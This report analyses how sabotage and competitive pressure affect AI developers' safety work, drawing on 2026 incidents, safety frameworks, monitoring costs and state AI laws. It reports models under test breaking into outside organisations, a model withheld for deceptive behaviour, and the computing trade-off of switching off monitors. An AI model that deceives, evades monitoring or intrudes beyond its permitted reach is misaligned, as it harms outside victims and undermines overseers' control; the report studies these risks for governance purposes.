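Outside evaluators gained access in some respects after the incidents, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shut them out. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, though it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Anthropic planned to show METR every transcript from its first three incidents.

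Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that in October OpenAI fired three members of its safety team who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three published a letter responding to the allegations against them, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dismissals would fit the lockdown route if they came from tighter control over information about the incident, but outsiders know too little to judge whether they did.

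On the whole, the two developers that described their responses in detail spent more on safety and gave up some speed. This is weak evidence against the idea that a damaged project automatically sacrifices safety work. As in the SolarWinds case, the incidents were public and had outside victims, so regulators and customers were watching. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena within weeks. The incidents were also safety failures, so better monitoring was the obvious fix. Secret damage to a training run would give a company neither of these reasons to invest in safety.

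### The cases on record

| Case | Intent | Part hit | Time to discovery | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Allegedly deliberate, by an insider | Model training | Up to three months | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Deliberate, by Anthropic on its own product | Some customers' AI research | Unclear; the limits lasted two days | Unknown |
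| OpenAI listening device, October 2026 | Alleged spying by an insider | Executive conference room | Unknown | None reported |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | Accident | OpenAI's research systems and a supplier | Ten weeks from the first message | Test data leaked; some tests stopped; monitoring expanded |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular, from April 2026 | Accident | Outside organisations | Three to four months for the earliest | Cyber tests stopped for up to six weeks |
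| Google's tests with Irregular, May 2026 | Accident | Three outside companies | Probably two to three months | Unclear |
| Meta's tests with Irregular, disclosed August 2026 | Accident | An outside company | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these cases involved a confirmed attack by a rival. The only alleged sabotage of a developer's own project affected training, and the cases that clearly affected safety work were accidents. This record is therefore a very weak basis for calculating how much safety work would lose relative to other work.

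Other cases have probably gone undisclosed. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern about two months after doing so, once rumours had spread online. Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, seven weeks after Anthropic had published its own. Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Booth reports that state laws did not oblige OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, because they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A sabotaged training run or a falsified safety test would seldom meet that threshold.

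The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that sabotage is rare. Suppose victims notice half of all attacks, recognise half of those as deliberate, and disclose a fifth of the ones they recognise. Then 5% of attacks would become public, and after ten attacks there would be a 60% chance that outsiders had heard of none.

Unreported cases may also differ from the known ones. Many of the 2026 accidents had victims outside the company, who could complain or go to the press, whereas sabotage of a project's own work might have none. A company that loses training time at least has a bill for the wasted computing, and ByteDance could sue over that loss. If safety tests falsely find no danger, the company has no obvious loss to investigate, so the public record probably misses sabotage of safety work more often than sabotage of training.

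## AI developers' safety work under competitive pressure

Sabotage would make an AI project fall behind, but developers also fall behind for ordinary reasons. How they treat safeguards under competitive pressure is therefore a fair guide to how a sabotaged project would behave. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that is merely slow still trusts its own systems and has no intruder to look for.

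### Promises that depend on rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company releases it or trains it further. Some contain clauses about what happens if a competitor is less careful.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework covering cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

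The conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, executives can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was revising the framework.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It replaced that promise in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged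 that this had not happened yet, so it loosened the promise in anticipation of pressure from rivals.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly no competitor is close. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

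Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| Event | OpenAI's clause (version 2) | Anthropic's promises (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage destroys the company's own lead | No effect | The promise to delay as leader ends |
| Sabotage sets back a company that was already behind | No effect | No promise to delay, unless all the relevant competitors are careful |
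| Sabotage cripples the company's closest rival | No effect | May create a promise to delay |
| A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | No automatic change |

Sabotage would not trigger OpenAI's clause directly, but if OpenAI lost months of training, its rivals would more often release first. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads is easier to undo, because a saboteur could end it just by damaging the training run. Anthropic would then be free to speed up, much as the race model predicts. But the promise depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, so if it didn't notice the damage, it would keep delaying after losing its lead.

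Anthropic could keep its safeguards even if the promise no longer applied. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. If it justified going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models were already creating similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve the risk report. The report would also have to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors'. These rules would slow down managers who wanted to cut safeguards the week after an attack and make the cuts harder to hide.

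### Testing time, computing and staff

Some evidence suggests that competition has already left less time for safety work. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The Financial Times had reported that testers were getting days for work that had once taken months, and that people close to the company blamed the pressure to stay ahead. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

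Both accounts could be true. Software can run a set of questions in an afternoon, a job that used to take people weeks. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation doesn't obviously help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

The best-known broken promise is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was meant to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, but it lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.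 The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because if a company's computing triples every year, 20% of the original amount is only about 2% of the total two years later. OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023, so the team's troubles show that safety work can lose out even at a company that hasn't fallen behind. A sabotaged company might have even less to spare for safety, but it would be hard to tell whether the attack caused a cut or the company would have made it anyway.

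More recently, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody seems to have lost a job. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI lost a single team that could see all the risks together, and a count of staff or chips would not show this loss.

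Safety staff can also leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior people who left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused some of its work that August. This gives managers a selfish reason to protect safety work after an attack, because if they don't, some of the people needed to rebuild the project might resign.

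### Safeguards missing from internal use

Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, said that developers often use their most powerful models internally before much safety testing and without safeguards (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, October 2026). Chan thought this might have contributed to that year's break-ins by models under test, but did not name a specific case.

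OpenAI and Anthropic had already conceded part of this in their accounts of the break-ins. OpenAI has since required Astra, its most capable line of models, to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and it monitors everything the models do internally. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

These gaps don't show that rivalry led developers to drop safeguards. Developers switch some safeguards off on purpose for cyber tests, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring was missing because the company had underestimated the model, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Competition may have left developers less time to think about safeguards, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

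Competition could matter more now that OpenAI has closed the gap, because the new monitoring uses a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts this at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models being monitored. Suppose a project uses 100 units of computing to run its AI agents and 20 to monitor them, and an attack destroys 12 of the 120. If the project keeps monitoring at the same rate, its agents get 90 units. If it turns the monitoring off, they get 108, which is more than before the attack, and few other cuts would hide the damage so quickly.

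### Decisions to slow down

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident comes closest to a public record of how an AI developer triages its work. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided case by case what could resume. Many Astra workloads had to wait for new, more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first.

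This is direct evidence against the idea that a developer in trouble restores safety work last. However, putting safety first probably delayed other work very little. Suppose safety work makes up 6% of the workloads and moving all of them takes 50 days. Moving safety work first would delay everything else by three days, while moving it last would make it wait 47 days. A manager who cared only slightly about safety would still put it first, unless the release date was only days away.

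OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, after meeting its new safety and security requirements. It had held the run back even though Anthropic had said, a few days before the August announcement, that Anthropic's safeguards made a pause on its own most capable models unnecessary. A written rule probably helped. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development once it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

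Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan when demand for Astra left it short of computing in September. This fits the earlier point that a company short of chips has much more to gain by limiting customers than by taking from a small safety budget, though it doesn't show that OpenAI left its safety budget untouched.

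Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had been due in October and was supposed to do more complex work with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gave deception as the reason. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

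Cancelling a finished model is costly, so this is better evidence than any promise in a framework. But OpenAI was under less pressure than a sabotaged company would be. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and demand was so high that it was turning subscribers away. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision may therefore have set OpenAI back by only a month or two. Customers also dislike being deceived, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back. A company that was a year behind, with a dangerous model that was pleasant to use, would face a much harder choice.

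Developers doubt that they can hold back alone for long. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

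At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, though the exact limits are still undecided. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab can fall behind if it holds back alone.

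Such limits would help a sabotaged developer keep its safeguards. The leader would reach a limit first and have to stop until it had shown that it was safe to continue, which would give the sabotaged developer time to catch up without skipping tests. But the limits would also make safety evidence a more valuable target for saboteurs, since a leader whose test results were ruined could not go on.

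### The dismissals at OpenAI and outside access

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks*, 2026).

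The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, one of the outside evaluators that examined the Hugging Face incident, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. They also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

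Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was shared. If the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI punished staff for the kind of contact that outside evaluation depends on. If the company's account is correct, it enforced a rule that any developer worried about spies would need. Even then, other safety staff may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators, because they can't tell exactly what the three did wrong. The harm to outside evaluation could be similar in both cases. OpenAI could limit that harm by publishing what staff may share with evaluators.

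A sabotage scare would probably make such rules stricter, because insiders are among the most likely saboteurs. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to cover, because it judged that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to the risks in question. A company that had just found a saboteur on its staff would presumably reconsider such an exclusion.

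Anthropic has already narrowed internal access to its risk reports without suffering an attack. Until July 2026, its policy gave all staff with ordinary clearance the full text. Version 3.4 of the policy guarantees it to only 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal cuts, so fewer people can now notice if a report has left something out.

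By contrast, the same policy gives outside reviewers every section of the report, although Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. Anthropic can remove only what the law or its legal rights require, and not material that is merely sensitive or might leak. This is a useful but narrow defence against lockdown, because the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. Reviewers are also entitled only to the report, not to the models or logs behind it.

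Anthropic could change these rules after an attack, as it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. But it has promised to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders would at least learn that their access had been reduced.

### What state laws would catch

Company promises are voluntary, but three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. Only California's was in force by early December 2026.

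| Law | In force | What might expose a dropped test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework that the developer must follow; a risk summary with each new model | The developer can change the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | A dropped test isn't an incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year | Audits don't begin until 2028 |

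SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A sabotaged company that secretly skipped a test named in its framework would break the law. It could lawfully drop the test by changing the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law does little to protect tests that the framework describes only vaguely. If a framework promises "rigorous evaluation" of a risk, the company could halve the number of tests and still say that it had complied.

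The legal frameworks can be narrower than the voluntary ones, too. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to comply with California and European Union requirements, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond them. If sabotage damaged OpenAI, it could presumably drop those practices without breaking the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models used solely inside the company only when they might get around human oversight. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in documents separate from its main policy.

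Incident-reporting rules would seldom reveal the sabotage itself. Under SB 53, even tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Its whistleblower provisions protect staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but they don't clearly protect staff who go to an outside evaluator such as METR.

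New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's fines have the same ceiling. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected to save a week by skipping tests, although the publicity and the risk of losing customers might.

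Illinois comes closest to checking whether tests took place. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But if a company drops a test at a random point in the year, the next audit is on average six months away. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of each other. At that pace, a company could release three more models before an auditor noticed.
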